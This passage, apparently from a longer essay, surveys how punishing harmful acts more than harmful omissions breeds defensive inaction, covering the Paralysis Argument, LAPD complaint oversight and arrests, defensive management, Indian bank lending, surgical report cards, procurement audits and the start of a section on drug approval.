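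Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *Asymmetric Justice* argues that a system that counts harms but not benefits makes inaction the best policy. With no reward for warranted action and no penalty for holding back, the threshold for acting rises to 1, so an agent never does better by acting. A surgeon who saves 95 patients and kills 5 would score −5, while a surgeon who never operates would score 0. Few real systems are this extreme. Surgeons receive pay and thanks, and most of the bystanders who punished anyone in the game also punished harmful omissions.

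### The case for treating acts more severely

Spranca and colleagues regard omission bias as a mistake, but they still accept several reasons for generally punishing harmful acts more than harmful omissions. People often fail to act because they don't know that anything is wrong, whereas harmful acts usually take more effort and involve worse motives. People who know that strangers may not help them also take more care of themselves, which is sometimes the most efficient way to prevent harm.

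Many philosophers hold that people have a right not to be harmed that is stronger than any claim to be helped. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) cites a case from Philippa Foot in which a driver is racing to save five people from the tide, and the only route is a narrow path on which one person is walking. Most people think it would be wrong to run over the walker. A defender of rights can say that the five people's need does not cancel the walker's claim against being killed.

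Morality can also reasonably demand only so much of people. Everyone can refrain from killing and still have most of life free for other things, but a duty to prevent every preventable death would never end. If failing to pay for a distant child's vaccine were as bad as killing the child, spending that money on an evening at a bar could be as bad as homicide.

Opponents reply that these arguments rest on intuitions that may be biased. Ritov and Baron imagine a choice between killing five people and letting ten die, where chance decides who is in each group. Everyone is twice as likely to die if the agent does nothing, so everyone would want the agent to act. This is a good argument about what a fully informed agent should do, but it is less useful for deciding how others should punish agents, because a judge rarely knows what the agent knew and false accusations of omission are easy to make.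 These practical reasons for punishing omissions less are weaker when someone has a clear duty and a camera records whether they carried it out.

### The Paralysis Argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the moral asymmetry leads to an absurd conclusion once people consider the distant future. They direct this argument against non-consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on more than its consequences.

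A drive to the supermarket to buy milk slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and therefore who is born. That person will affect other people's journeys, so the differences multiply. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so roughly one motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal one. Over the centuries, the drive may cause thousands of deaths and prevent about as many.

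Many non-consequentialists accept that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it, and stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit. MacAskill and Mogensen add that actively benefiting people is no better than letting them benefit. Suppose the drive will cause 100 deaths and prevent 100, and causing a death counts twice as much as saving a life. The drive then scores 100 − 200 = −100, plus the value of the milk. Someone who stays at home merely allows whatever deaths and rescues follow, and these cancel out. On this argument, people should do as little as possible, because the remote effects of acting far outweigh the foreseeable ones.

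If causing a death counts for more than saving a life, and allowing a death counts for nothing, the threshold for acting is above 0.5. Nobody can know whether the remote effects of a drive will be good or bad, so the probability *p* that they will be good stays at 0.5, and the drive never meets the threshold.

The philosopher James Lenman has defended an obvious reply, that unforeseeable effects don't matter morally. MacAskill and Mogensen object that if "unforeseeable" means "below some fixed probability", a person could ignore a button's tiny chance of killing a million people as readily as the same chance of killing one. They conclude that any sensible cut-off must weigh probability against the size of the harm, which their argument already does. Lenman's idea works better as a rule for penalties than as a moral principle, because the threat of punishment can't deter people from causing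 harm they can't foresee. Employers and courts that count only foreseeable harm can therefore punish harmful acts more than harmful omissions without punishing everyday acts, such as a trip to the shop, for their unforeseeable effects.

Others say that a driver doesn't *do* the harm if it comes about through other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an arms dealer who sells to a brutal dictator. The dealer seems to share in the killing, even though the dictator gives the orders and could have bought the weapons elsewhere. A long and obscure chain of causes doesn't show that the driver didn't do the harm either. Someone who presses a button on a mysterious machine, knowing that it will kill a person, has killed that person however many parts the machine contains.

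A more promising reply is that the drive is fair to everyone in advance. It is as likely to help any given stranger as to hurt them, and the driver gets milk, so nobody has grounds to object beforehand. In response, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a town considering an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. MacAskill and Mogensen think buying it would be wrong even though every resident may be safer on average. Not everyone will share this intuition, and anyone who would approve the ambulance can also approve the drive. The cases also differ because the town knows how its ambulance will kill people, while the driver has no such knowledge about the drive.

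The driver might also claim that people who owe their existence to the drive cannot be worse off because of it. But those people will affect many others who would have existed anyway. MacAskill and Mogensen expect hundreds or thousands of years to pass before everyone affected owes their existence to the drive.

MacAskill and Mogensen's answer is least secure on whether staying still counts as merely allowing things to happen. If an earthquake throws a man on top of someone who cannot breathe under his weight, he kills that person by lying there. Staying at home also changes who is born. They think inactivity normally counts as allowing, but they admit they are not entirely confident that their argument requires immobility.

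MacAskill and Mogensen favour a different response. The argument weighs small, foreseeable benefits such as milk against vast unknown effects, but people can also act to improve the distant future itself, for example by reducing the risk of a pandemic that could end humanity. The expected benefits of such actions can be large enough to compete with the unknown harms. However, non-consequentialists would then have to devote their whole lives to such projects, and so give up the modest view of duty that made the asymmetry attractive. If they don't, MacAskill and Mogensen conclude, they must revise the asymmetry itself.

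## Police officers when only over-policing draws complaints

Police departments that rely on complaints from the public hear more about wrongful action than about neglect. Someone who is handcuffed too roughly knows what happened and who did it, but a burglary victim whose case the police barely investigated knows only that nobody was arrested, which is how most burglary cases end anyway.

*Drive and Wave* (Prendergast 2021), a working paper on the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), models how officers respond to this imbalance and measures what they did when the department changed how it handled complaints. "Drive and wave" is what officers call staying in the patrol car.

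### The officer's three options

In Prendergast's model, an officer dealing with a crime can disengage, engage the suspect lawfully, or engage with excessive force, meaning anything beyond his legal powers. His chance of making an arrest is *a*₀ if he disengages, *a*₁ if he engages lawfully and *a*₂ if he uses excessive force. An arrest is worth *r* to him, and engaging takes effort *c*.

The suspect can complain about force, and the victim can complain about neglect. Suspect oversight, *S*, is the probability that force leads to a penalty, and victim oversight, *V*, is the probability that neglect does. Each equals the probability that the department investigates the complaint multiplied by the probability that the complaint proves credible. The penalty is Δ in either case.

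Encounters do not always go to plan. With probability φ the officer does what he intended, but with probability 1 − φ an officer who meant to avoid force ends up using it, or an investigator wrongly concludes that he did. The three payoffs are then

- disengage: *a*₀*r* − *V*Δ
- engage without force: *a*₁*r* − (1 − φ)*S*Δ − *c*
- engage with force: *a*₂*r* − φ*S*Δ − *c*

Suppose an arrest is worth 1 to the officer and the effort of engaging subtracts 0.1. He makes an arrest 50% of the time if he engages without force, 70% of the time if he uses force, and never if he disengages. Nine encounters in ten go as he intends, the penalty is 10, and nobody checks for neglect. His expected payoff is then 0 for disengaging, 0.4 − *S* for engaging without force, and 0.6 − 9*S* for engaging with force.

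| Suspect oversight (*S*) | Victim oversight (*V*) | Disengage | Engage without force | Engage with force | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.51 | Uses force |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | −1.20 | Engages without force |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −3.90 | Disengages |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −3.90 | Engages without force |

The officer uses force when *S* is below 0.025, engages without force when *S* is between 0.025 and 0.4, and disengages when *S* is above 0.4. Complaints from suspects therefore improve his conduct up to a point, but beyond that they cause him to disengage.

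The officer withdraws because he fears punishment for an encounter he meant to handle properly. If φ were 1, a careful officer would risk no punishment by engaging, so no amount of suspect oversight would make him withdraw. If encounters went wrong one time in twenty instead of one in ten, he would keep working until *S* reached 0.8. The earlier formula for the action threshold assumed that only unwarranted action draws a penalty. Here penalties also fall on some officers who were right to act and tried to act lawfully, so a penalty aimed at force also deters ordinary police work.

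Some officers never reach the useful middle range, where they would engage without force. If the burden of engaging were 0.5 instead of 0.1, perhaps because the beat is dangerous, the net benefit of engaging without force would be −*S*, which is never better than staying in the car. As oversight tightens, that officer switches directly from using force to disengaging when *S* reaches about 0.022.

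Victim oversight penalizes officers for disengaging. In the last row of the table, the first officer loses 0.5 on average by disengaging and only 0.1 by working lawfully, so he goes back to work. With *V* at 0.05, the more reluctant officer also works lawfully, as long as *S* is between 0.025 and 0.5.

Prendergast applies the same reasoning to body cameras. Suppose the department investigates half of all complaints about force and half of those prove credible, so that *S* is 0.25 and the first officer engages lawfully. If cameras made every investigated complaint credible, *S* would rise to 0.5 and he would disengage. The model holds φ fixed when the cameras arrive, although recordings would probably also raise φ by clearing officers who behaved well.

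### Los Angeles, 1998 to 2006

In the late 1990s the LAPD discovered serious crimes by members of an anti-gang squad in its Rampart district. One officer had robbed a bank, and another had stolen three kilos of cocaine from an evidence room. The scandal led to more than 100 overturned convictions and $125 million in legal settlements.

From 1998, the department sent every complaint from the public to its Internal Affairs Division. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 9,244 in 2000, and the department upheld about half of them. It removed an average of 13 officers a year for misconduct between 1992 and 1997, but dismissed 60 in 1998.

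An officer could not get a promotion or transfer while a complaint was open, and in 1999 the average investigation took 8.8 months. Even an unfounded complaint could therefore hold back a career, and many officers believed gang members were coordinating complaints against the officers who gave them the most trouble. In a 1999 survey, 80% of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake. In the model's terms, they thought φ was well below 1.

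By late 2002, the LAPD had thousands of complaints waiting for investigation. The monitor of its federal reform agreement warned that the backlog threatened the whole programme. Five days later, the department told its officers that commanders could dismiss complaints they considered minor or frivolous, but it did not publicise the change.

The department upheld 5,105 complaints in 2002 and only 1,899 in 2005, including those from its own staff. From 2007 to 2009 it upheld 36 of 2,869 complaints of unauthorised force and none of 800 complaints of racial profiling. Some of the rejected complaints were surely unfounded, but the department upheld so few that an officer who did use excessive force had little reason to fear a complaint from the person he used it on.

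Arrests per reported crime fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002 and were back at their 1998 level by 2006. For the more serious offences, such as robbery and burglary, they fell by 29% and later recovered about half of that loss. Most of the fall came in 2000. Prendergast attributes the delay to the slow complaints process, since officers needed time to see how a complaint affected a colleague's career.

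The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department is a useful comparison because it polices neighbouring areas and did not change its oversight. After 1998, its arrests per crime varied by no more than 4%. The nine sheriff's stations surrounded by LAPD territory showed no comparable swing, and neither did arrests inside the city by other agencies, such as the FBI and the California Highway Patrol. Within the LAPD, arrests per crime fell at 17 of the 18 stations after the first change.

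The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Prendergast also compared LAPD stations with sheriff's stations statistically, using serious crimes other than aggravated assault. The average fall over the years 1999 to 2002 was about 26% when rare crimes such as homicide counted as much as common ones, but only 12% when he weighted the results by the number of crimes.

Officers who want to avoid complaints can most easily ignore offences that nobody reports. Prostitution arrests fell by 40%, and narcotics arrests fell by 40% to 45%, depending on which of Prendergast's figures is used. Narcotics arrests later recovered completely. Other arrests fell too, by 34%. If complaints from victims had kept officers working on burglaries and robberies, those arrests should have fallen much less than drug arrests. Prendergast takes the small gap as a sign that victim oversight was weak everywhere,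 although his station-level estimates of the gap are too noisy to settle the question.

When oversight loosened, officers became more active in other ways. Street stops rose from about 587,000 in 2002 to 874,000 in 2006, and use of force per serious crime rose by more than a third between 2002 and 2003. The Sheriff's Department, which did not publish figures on stops, recorded no similar rise in use of force.

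Arrest rates fell furthest in mainly Hispanic neighbourhoods and least in white ones. Prendergast estimates that the reduction was about 10% greater for the average Hispanic resident than for the average white resident. The evidence for this difference is weaker than for the overall fall, since the regression result is significant only at the 10% level.

The scandal might have changed how the public treated the police after 1997, but it cannot easily explain a recovery that followed an unannounced administrative change. A harder problem is that the LAPD also got a new chief, William Bratton, in autumn 2002. A new chief can make officers work harder for reasons unrelated to complaints, and Prendergast does not discuss this among his alternative explanations. Bratton's arrival cannot explain the fall after 1998, though, and the two changes together are more convincing than either alone.

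### Whether the lost arrests were worth making

Critics of aggressive policing could welcome a fall in arrests, because some arrests rest on excessive force or weak evidence, and stricter oversight ought to prevent them. In the model's worked example, when an officer gives up force but keeps working, his chance of making an arrest drops from 70% to 50%. A department of such officers would make 29% fewer arrests without neglecting anybody.

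Prendergast replies that arrests for violent crime fell about as much as arrests for minor offences, so officers were not merely skipping the trivial cases, and that officers themselves described their behaviour as withdrawal. In a 2003 survey, almost 90% agreed that fear of unfair discipline stopped many colleagues from being proactive. Officers had an interest in blaming the complaints system, but the Rampart review panel heard similar accounts, including that officers would act only on radio calls to avoid having to justify approaching anyone.

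He does not claim that the reform did more harm than good. He argues that people disagree about how much rough policing is worth accepting to solve a crime, and he declines to settle the question. There is also too little data to settle it, because the LAPD has consistent figures on force only from 2001. Nobody can say how much excessive force the 1998 reform prevented, which is the main benefit to weigh against the lost arrests.

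Arrest counts also do not show how many of the missing arrests would have led to a conviction. Ba, Rim and Rivera (2024) point out in *The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests* that an arrest record can affect many parts of a person's life, and they treat reducing arrests without convictions as a goal in its own right.

The most serious harm would be extra deaths. Between 1998 and 2002, homicides rose by 49% in LAPD territory but did not change in the sheriff's areas. Homicides in LAPD territory then fell by 35% by 2006. Prendergast thinks deterrence could explain this pattern, because arrests per homicide dropped from 1.08 to 0.67, a change large enough for potential killers to notice. The chance of arrest for a burglary fell only from 0.17 to 0.12, and he draws no conclusion about crime as a whole.

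He cautions that the homicide comparison is less secure because homicides were already falling faster in LAPD territory than in the sheriff's before 1998.

The arrest figures raise a further doubt about Prendergast's explanation. If homicides rose by 49% while arrests per homicide fell from 1.08 to 0.67, the number of homicide arrests fell by only about 8%. Most of the drop in the arrest rate came from the rise in killings, so the lower rate may be as much a result of the violence as a cause of it. Gang violence might still have grown because officers made fewer stops and drug arrests, but Prendergast proposes a different mechanism.

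### Oversight with and without a scandal

Since 1994, the US Department of Justice has had the power to investigate a police force for a "pattern or practice" of violating people's rights. Devi and Fryer (2020), in *Policing the Police*, studied 27 of these investigations in larger cities. They estimated how much crime each city would have had without the investigation by using a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other cities chosen to resemble it before the investigation.

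In five of the cities (Baltimore, Chicago, Cincinnati, Riverside and Ferguson), the investigation followed a black civilian's death at the hands of police, which drew national attention. Over the next two years, these cities had an estimated 893 more homicides and 33,472 more felonies than expected. Crime fell in the other 22 cities, which averaged about 6 fewer homicides per 100,000 residents over two years, compared with about 21 more in the five.

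Devi and Fryer think the most likely cause of the increase is a sudden drop in police activity. Chicago officers recorded 1,132 contacts with civilians on the day before the announcement and 359 on a day three weeks later. In St. Louis, which supplied the policing data for the Ferguson case, officers started 7,507 activities on their own initiative in the first half of the month of the announcement and 3,482 in a similar period ten weeks later. Contacts in Riverside fell by 54% in a month. The investigations that did not follow a notorious death had no effect on the amount of policing, so an investigation alone evidently did not make officers do less.

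Outrage over the deaths could also explain the rise in crime, because residents who distrust the police may stop calling them or giving evidence, even if officers work as hard as before. Devi and Fryer reply that notorious shootings without an investigation produced no jump in crime. But the shootings that lead to investigations may also be the ones that cause the most anger. The five cities averaged about 46 news articles in the month of the announcement, compared with about 7 in the others.

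Five cities is also a very small sample. Devi and Fryer report that their estimates for these cities easily pass a permutation test, which measures how often an effect as large would appear if the investigations had been assigned at random. But they concede that their data cannot show whether later investigations would have the same effect or whether these five took place in an unusual period.

Ba and Rivera (2019), in *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct*, tried to separate the effects of oversight from those of public outrage. They looked for times when Chicago officers had new reason to worry about complaints but the public had no new reason to be angry. Rivera's dissertation, *Essays on the Economics of Policing and Crime* (2023), describes two such times, both after unexpected court rulings that drew almost no public reaction. The police union sent its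 members memos warning them how complaints could hurt their careers.

Ba and Rivera compared Chicago immediately before and after the memos, and also with a synthetic control. Serious complaints fell significantly, while crime and police effort did not change. But after a major policing scandal in the same city, complaints and crime rose, and officers made fewer stops and used less force. Ba and Rivera conclude that studies based on scandals blame oversight for effects that partly come from the public's reaction. The study was later published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* as *The effect of police oversight on crime and misconduct allegations* (Rivera and Ba, 2023). The papers by Prendergast and by Devi and Fryer circulated as working papers.

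This criticism weakens Devi and Fryer's case more than Prendergast's, since Prendergast makes the same complaint about scandal-based research and calls Ba and Rivera's approach the closest to his own. The LAPD's 2002 change also happened without the public's knowledge. Yet Los Angeles officers became more active when oversight loosened, while Chicago officers did not change their behaviour when it tightened.

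The model can fit both results. A modest rise in *S* makes a rough officer more careful, and a large one makes him disengage. A union memo is plausibly a modest change, whereas the LAPD dismissed several times as many officers as before and left officers facing thousands of complaints that could harm their careers. This is a guess because nobody has measured *S* or φ on the same scale in the two cities. Without such measurements, nobody can use the model to predict what a new reform will do, since it fits withdrawal and its absence equally well.

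Other studies of individual officers mostly agree with Ba and Rivera. Kyle Rozema and Max Schanzenbach found that Chicago officers committed less misconduct after the department upheld an allegation against them, with no sign that they had disengaged, according to the abstract in the Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*. Mikdash (2023) found that internal oversight did not reduce police effort, though it did not reduce the use of force either, even when an officer was suspended.

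*Strengthening Police Oversight* (2022) partly reconciles these findings. It used Chicago's nearly random assignment of complaints to supervising investigators, some of whom were much more likely than others to open a full investigation. Before a scandal, officers whose cases went to a stricter supervisor made more arrests than those whose cases went to a lenient one, but after it they made fewer. The effect of scrutiny seems to have depended on the climate in which officers faced it, though one scandal in one city is a narrow basis for a general rule.

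### Giving victims a say

Prendergast compares police complaints with complaints to Amazon. A customer who doesn't complain has probably received the parcel, but a suspect's silence may mean either that the officer behaved well or that he drove past without stopping.

Victims could in principle report neglect, but they rarely do so effectively. Only about 20% of serious crimes in Los Angeles led to an arrest, so a victim who saw no arrest had little evidence of neglect. The LAPD did punish "neglect of duty", but mostly for breaches of procedure, such as failing to fasten a passenger's seatbelt. In the first quarter of 2005, only 9 of the 71 neglect complaints it upheld concerned a failure to investigate properly.

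A difficult complaints process may discourage crime victims most. *Going the Extra Mile*, Bocar Ba's study of complaints in Chicago, found that the difficulty of complaining deters civilians from reporting on the police, and that the effect is largest for possible crime victims who were seeking help.

Prendergast therefore argues that suspect and victim oversight should rise together. In the worked example, the first officer needs no victim oversight until *S* passes 0.4. After that, every further 0.1 of suspect oversight requires another 0.01 of victim oversight to keep him at work. Even this small increase is hard to achieve, because victims can seldom prove neglect. If only one neglect complaint in fifty proves credible, the department must investigate half of all such complaints to bring *V* up to 0.01.

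Changing the penalties is a poor way to make up for a low chance of detecting neglect. Dismissal is roughly the worst thing a department can do to an officer, so the department cannot keep raising the penalty for neglect. It could reduce the penalty for force instead, but that would make force more attractive. Paying officers for arrests would also make force more attractive, and it would encourage false arrests. A street officer in Los Angeles made only five or six arrests a year for serious crimes, too few to distinguish an idle officer from an unlucky one.

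Prendergast suggests making it easier for a complaint of neglect to trigger an investigation or, since victims know so little, having the department check a random sample of unsolved cases. A reviewer would read each file and decide whether the officer had followed up properly. If a single case reveals too little, the department could instead monitor randomly chosen officers over many cases. These checks would not depend on complaints, but a review of case files would miss a drug deal that an officer saw and never recorded. If reviewers mistook hopeless cases for neglected ones, officers might also make pointless inquiries, and perhaps pointless arrests, to show activity in the file.

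## Fear of investigation in lending, procurement and medicine

A police officer who fears complaints can stay in the patrol car. Similarly, among professionals who fear investigation, a loan officer can renew last year's loan without reconsidering it, a purchasing officer can pick the procedure with the fewest steps for an auditor to check, and a surgeon can prescribe drugs instead of operating. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis use the title phrase to describe public officials who hold back, or decide differently, because they fear a personal loss.

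Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, define a defensive decision as one in which a manager ranks an option as best for the organisation but deliberately chooses a second-best option that protects him. They surveyed 950 managers in a public administration about the ten most important decisions each had made in the past year. On average, 2.5 of the ten were defensive. About 80% of the managers admitted to at least one, and 17% said that at least half of their decisions were defensive. The Max Planck Society's *Play it safe!* (2019) names a harsh attitude to mistakes and a lack of open communication as the main causes.

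The managers all worked for one institution and were reporting on themselves, so some may have hidden embarrassing decisions, while others may have remembered ordinary caution as self-protection. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) provide firmer evidence about causes in *Coping with uncertainty*, an experiment that gave imaginary scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. Managers made more defensive decisions when they had an inauthentic leader and also lacked psychological safety, meaning confidence that they could admit a mistake without suffering for it. As a first estimate, the researchers put the opportunities lost to defensive decisions at 10.8% of the organisation's annual revenue.

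Few officials will tell an auditor that they chose an option they knew was second best, so most research relies on records of what they did. These records are ambiguous. If officials lend, buy or build less after an investigation, the drop may be under-action by honest officials who have become afraid, or it may only mean that dishonest ones have stopped stealing.

### Indian loan officers who leave loans unchanged

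Government-owned banks supplied 71% of India's bank credit in 2006. The law treats their staff as public servants, so a loan that goes bad can lead to a corruption inquiry by the Central Vigilance Commission, a federal body. An inquiry can last years, and an officer may lose a posting or promotion even if investigators clear him. He earns little or nothing extra for a good loan, and nobody punishes him for being too cautious. In the earlier formula, *G* and *M* are both close to 0, so his threshold for acting is close to 1.

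The Commission denied that bankers had reason to be afraid. In 1999, it recommended a major or minor penalty in 60% of the cases it received, and one of its officials took this as a sign of fairness. Inquiries were also rare. Over 15 years, only 1.2% of bank branches reported a suspected fraud.

Banerjee, Cole and Duflo (2004), in *Banking Reform in India*, examined files on 253 firms from one of the better public banks. In 64% of renewals, the credit limit was exactly the same as the year before. Inflation was at least 5%, so these limits fell in real terms, and in 73% of these cases the firm's sales had grown. Renewing a loan unchanged is safe for an officer because the original decision was made by a predecessor, who has often moved on.

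Banerjee and colleagues found no difference between long-standing and new clients in how much past limits mattered. If the old limit summarised everything the bank had learned about a firm, keeping it might be sensible, but past limits should then matter more for long-standing clients. But laziness would explain the inertia as well as fear does, since officers on fixed salaries had little to gain from reconsidering a loan.

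Officers can also delay a decision by passing it to a superior. This protects customers only if the superior is willing to decide, but a working group set up by India's central bank noticed "a marked reluctance at various levels to take any credit decision". None of the lending studies counted how many decisions officers referred to superiors, so the amount of business that stalled this way is unknown.

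To separate fear from laziness, *Default and Punishment* (Banerjee, Cole and Duflo, 2009) looks at what happened after a bank discovered a fraud. It combines fraud reports with quarterly lending figures for about 43,000 branches. A branch normally had a 0.08% chance of reporting a suspected fraud in any one year. In the year after a discovery, that chance was 2.3 percentage points higher, so the branch's staff had reason to expect closer scrutiny.

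In the quarter after a discovery, credit at these branches grew about 3.7 percentage points less than at other branches. Average growth was 3.5% a quarter, so lending practically stopped growing. Over two years, the shortfall reached about 20%.

Most of the frauds were small compared with the branch's total lending, so their removal cannot account for the drop. Other branches of the same bank in the same town also slowed briefly, although nobody had caught their staff doing anything wrong. Both facts suggest that officers feared investigation. But corrupt officers in those branches may have been afraid too, and investigators probably cut off failing firms that the affected branch should have abandoned earlier. Banerjee and colleagues concede that they cannot easily tell whether the lasting fall in lending was good or bad. They lean towards thinking it was bad, because earlier research found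 that many Indian firms could have used more credit profitably.

Most of the estimates may also look more certain than they are, because they don't account for how similar a branch's results tend to be from one quarter to the next. When the researchers corrected for this in their main analysis, three of the eight quarterly estimates after a discovery were no longer distinguishable from zero, but the large drop in the first quarter remained clear.

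Fear of punishment can also make an officer lend too much. When a firm cannot repay, the officer can record the default and face an inquiry, or lend it enough to repay the old loan and hope the firm recovers. Bankers call the second option evergreening. It postpones the penalty but risks a larger default later, so it appeals most to an officer who expects less scrutiny later and the same penalty however much the bank loses.

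Penalties in Indian banks were fairly flat. Of the 76 senior officials whose punishments the Commission published, 46 received a pay cut and 21 lost their jobs, although frauds at that level probably involved very large sums. In the affected branches, overdue loans rose in the year of the discovery, dipped the year after and then rose again. Evergreening would produce this pattern, but the dip was not statistically significant. If evergreening is the explanation, the inquiries led officers to neglect sound firms while propping up failing ones, much as the thief in Stigler's example has no reason to stop at five dollars when the penalty for stealing more is the same.

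*Financial misconduct, fear of prosecution and bank lending*, a more recent study of Indian banks from 2008 to 2018, finds an effect in the same direction. State-owned banks responded to misconduct by lending less and buying more risk-free assets. The effect was small, as a 10% increase in misconduct reduced lending by 0.2%. Public-sector bankers who spoke anonymously for BloombergQuint's *Bankers Breathe Easier As Government Amends Prevention Of Corruption Act* said that fear of investigators particularly limited the help they gave struggling companies, such as accepting partial repayment or restructuring a debt. Even when such a decision saves most of the money, it leaves a visible loss on record.

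### Choosing safe cases

An official who has to keep working can still choose cases that are unlikely to go wrong. To measure this, Banerjee and colleagues calculated how often borrowers in each industry had paid late in 1992, then used each branch's mix of industries to predict its share of late loans. A year after a fraud came to light, the predicted share fell by about eight percentage points, slightly more than one standard deviation. The measure does not depend on whether the branch's own borrowers repaid, so it reflects the officers' choice of borrowers rather than luck.

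Fear of investigation can lead officials to make the choice that looks innocent. *Anti-Corruption Campaign, Stereotyping, and the Resurgence of the SOEs* concerns Chinese city officials, who decide which developers get land. Among officials charged with corruption between 2012 and 2018, 59.4% had taken at least one bribe connected with real estate, and nearly all the bribes came from private developers. After the national anti-corruption campaign began, state-owned firms' share of residential land rose relative to their share of industrial land. The researchers suggest that selling to a private developer makes an official look corrupt, so even honest officials prefer state-owned buyers, including when a private firm would do the job better. The shift could also have happened because corrupt officials stopped taking bribes to favour private firms.

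In medicine, researchers can follow the patients whom doctors turn away. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. The cards gave death rates for hospitals or surgeons, adjusted for how ill their patients were. The adjustment could use only recorded information, and surgeons often know more about a patient's condition than the records show.

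Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients a year. Ninety have a 2% risk of dying and ten have a 20% risk, so on average 3.8 die. The official formula misses some of what makes the ten so ill and puts their risk at 12%, which gives an expected total of 3.0. The surgeon appears to have 27% more deaths than expected, although he has operated well. If he turns the ten away, he has 1.8 deaths against an expected 1.8, and his record looks normal. If those ten patients have a 30% risk of dying without surgery, on average one more of them dies than if he had operated, and that death does not appear on his record.

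*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) used national records from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, to study patients who might need heart surgery. The report cards clearly improved the matching of patients to hospitals. But hospitals also performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the cards did not cover. Spending rose and health outcomes worsened, especially for sicker patients.

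Sicker patients did worse, which shows that many of the missing operations would have helped. If surgeons had stopped performing only useless operations, these patients should have done no worse. Their decline is therefore stronger evidence of under-action than a fall in lending. However, the study's conclusion is limited to the short run, and surgeons or the scoring formula could have improved later.

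Making scores public seems to encourage surgeons to select patients. *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reports that researchers have found this selection when scores are public, but little sign of it when they stay private. Public scores also change which surgeons patients choose, which makes it difficult to separate surgeons' choices from patients' choices.

### Procedure at the expense of results

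Auditors usually check whether officials followed the rules. A procedure with more rules gives them more to check, even if it is the better procedure. Chile's purchasing regulations favour auctions, in which suppliers compete openly, over direct contracts with a chosen supplier. But an auction involves more steps, so an official has more chances to make a mistake.

In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024) compared Chilean public bodies that scored just above or just below a cut-off used in selecting bodies for audit. These should otherwise be similar, and the researchers found no significant sign that any had manipulated their scores. Audits caused officials to use fewer auctions. Fewer suppliers competed, and small, local and existing suppliers became more likely to win.

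Auditors ran more than twice as many checks on auctions as on similar direct contracts, and detected twice as many infractions in them. In the 2023 version of their paper, Gerardino and colleagues add that purchasing officers considered the consequences of an infraction severe. An officer who gave the contract directly to a familiar supplier therefore had less to fear than one who held an auction.

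Reduced corruption is a poor explanation for this result, because officials moved away from the more transparent method. The size of the damage is less clear, since an earlier version of the paper by Pomeranz, Gerardino and Litschig reports only suggestive evidence that prices rose. In this case, a fairly simple remedy may be for auditors to give direct contracts as much attention as auctions.

Rules can also be too slow or too vague for officials to finish their work without informal shortcuts. *Frightened Mandarins* (Wang, 2022) argues that China's anti-corruption campaign made local officials afraid to take these shortcuts. Inspectors visited different places at different times between 2012 and 2017, so Wang could compare places that had been inspected with places that had not yet been. After an inspection, officials proposed less land for development. Wang found similar effects on revenue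 collection and environmental regulation.

The result for environmental regulation supports his argument. If inspections had only stopped bribery, officials should have enforced pollution rules more strictly, since polluters could no longer pay them to ignore violations. The result for land development is harder to interpret because bribery was so common there, and some of the projects that didn't go ahead may have been intended mainly to enrich the officials approving them.

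Other evidence from China points to less corruption. Chen and Zhong (2017), in *The Economic Impact of China's Anti-Corruption Campaign*, found that inspections reduced the total registered capital of new businesses by 0.9%, mostly in industries prone to corruption, such as construction. Land became 3.9% more expensive, mainly in sales outside the open market, which suggests that officials had stopped selling it cheaply to favoured buyers. But Shi, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Corruption, Land, and Housing*, found that the campaign reduced land prices by 29.5%. They used provincial data from 2005 to 2019, whereas Chen and Zhong used monthly county data. Because the two studies found opposite effects, land prices cannot show how much of the campaign's effect came from fear.

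Brazil's audits pose the same problem for public health. The federal government began auditing randomly chosen municipalities in 2003. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Litschig and Zamboni, 2011) reports an experiment in which raising the annual audit risk by about 20 percentage points reduced corruption in local purchasing. *Could Corruption Be Good For Your Health?* (2016) describes a paper in which Guilherme Lichand, Marcos Lopes and Marcelo Medeiros examined whether health services suffered as a result. They compared health spending before and after the audit programme and found much less over-invoicing and manipulation of contracts, but also fewer hospital beds and lower immunisation coverage.

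Spending fell so far that corruption per dollar spent rose. This can happen even when total corruption falls. If a town halves its spending and loses a third less to corruption than before, the share it loses rises by a third. Lichand and his co-authors suggest that officials bought less either because they could no longer profit from purchases or because they feared punishment for mistakes, and their results fit both explanations. Patients lose either way, but the remedies differ, because clearer rules would help officials who feared making mistakes but not those who worked only for bribes.

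Later work casts doubt on whether audits harmed health. *The effects of corruption on healthcare outcomes of Brazilian municipalities* uses audits from 2006 to 2018 and finds that they reduced fetal deaths in poorer municipalities, with a larger effect where auditors had uncovered serious corruption. That study covers different years and measures health differently, so it does not refute the earlier one, but it suggests that the benefit of recovering stolen money can outweigh the harm from caution where the theft was serious enough.

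### Drug approval

A regulator who approves a harmful drug can expect lawsuits, hearings and newspaper stories about people who took it. If the regulator delays a good drug, some patients die whom it could have saved, but their families may never learn this. Critics therefore argue that regulators demand too much evidence.

In a drug trial, a type I error means concluding that a useless drug works, and a type II error means missing a drug that does work. By convention, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a 2.5% chance of the first error. If α is the chance of a type I error and β the chance of a type II error, the expected harm from a decision is

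P(useless) × α × (harm of approving a useless drug) + P(effective) × β × (harm of rejecting an effective drug)

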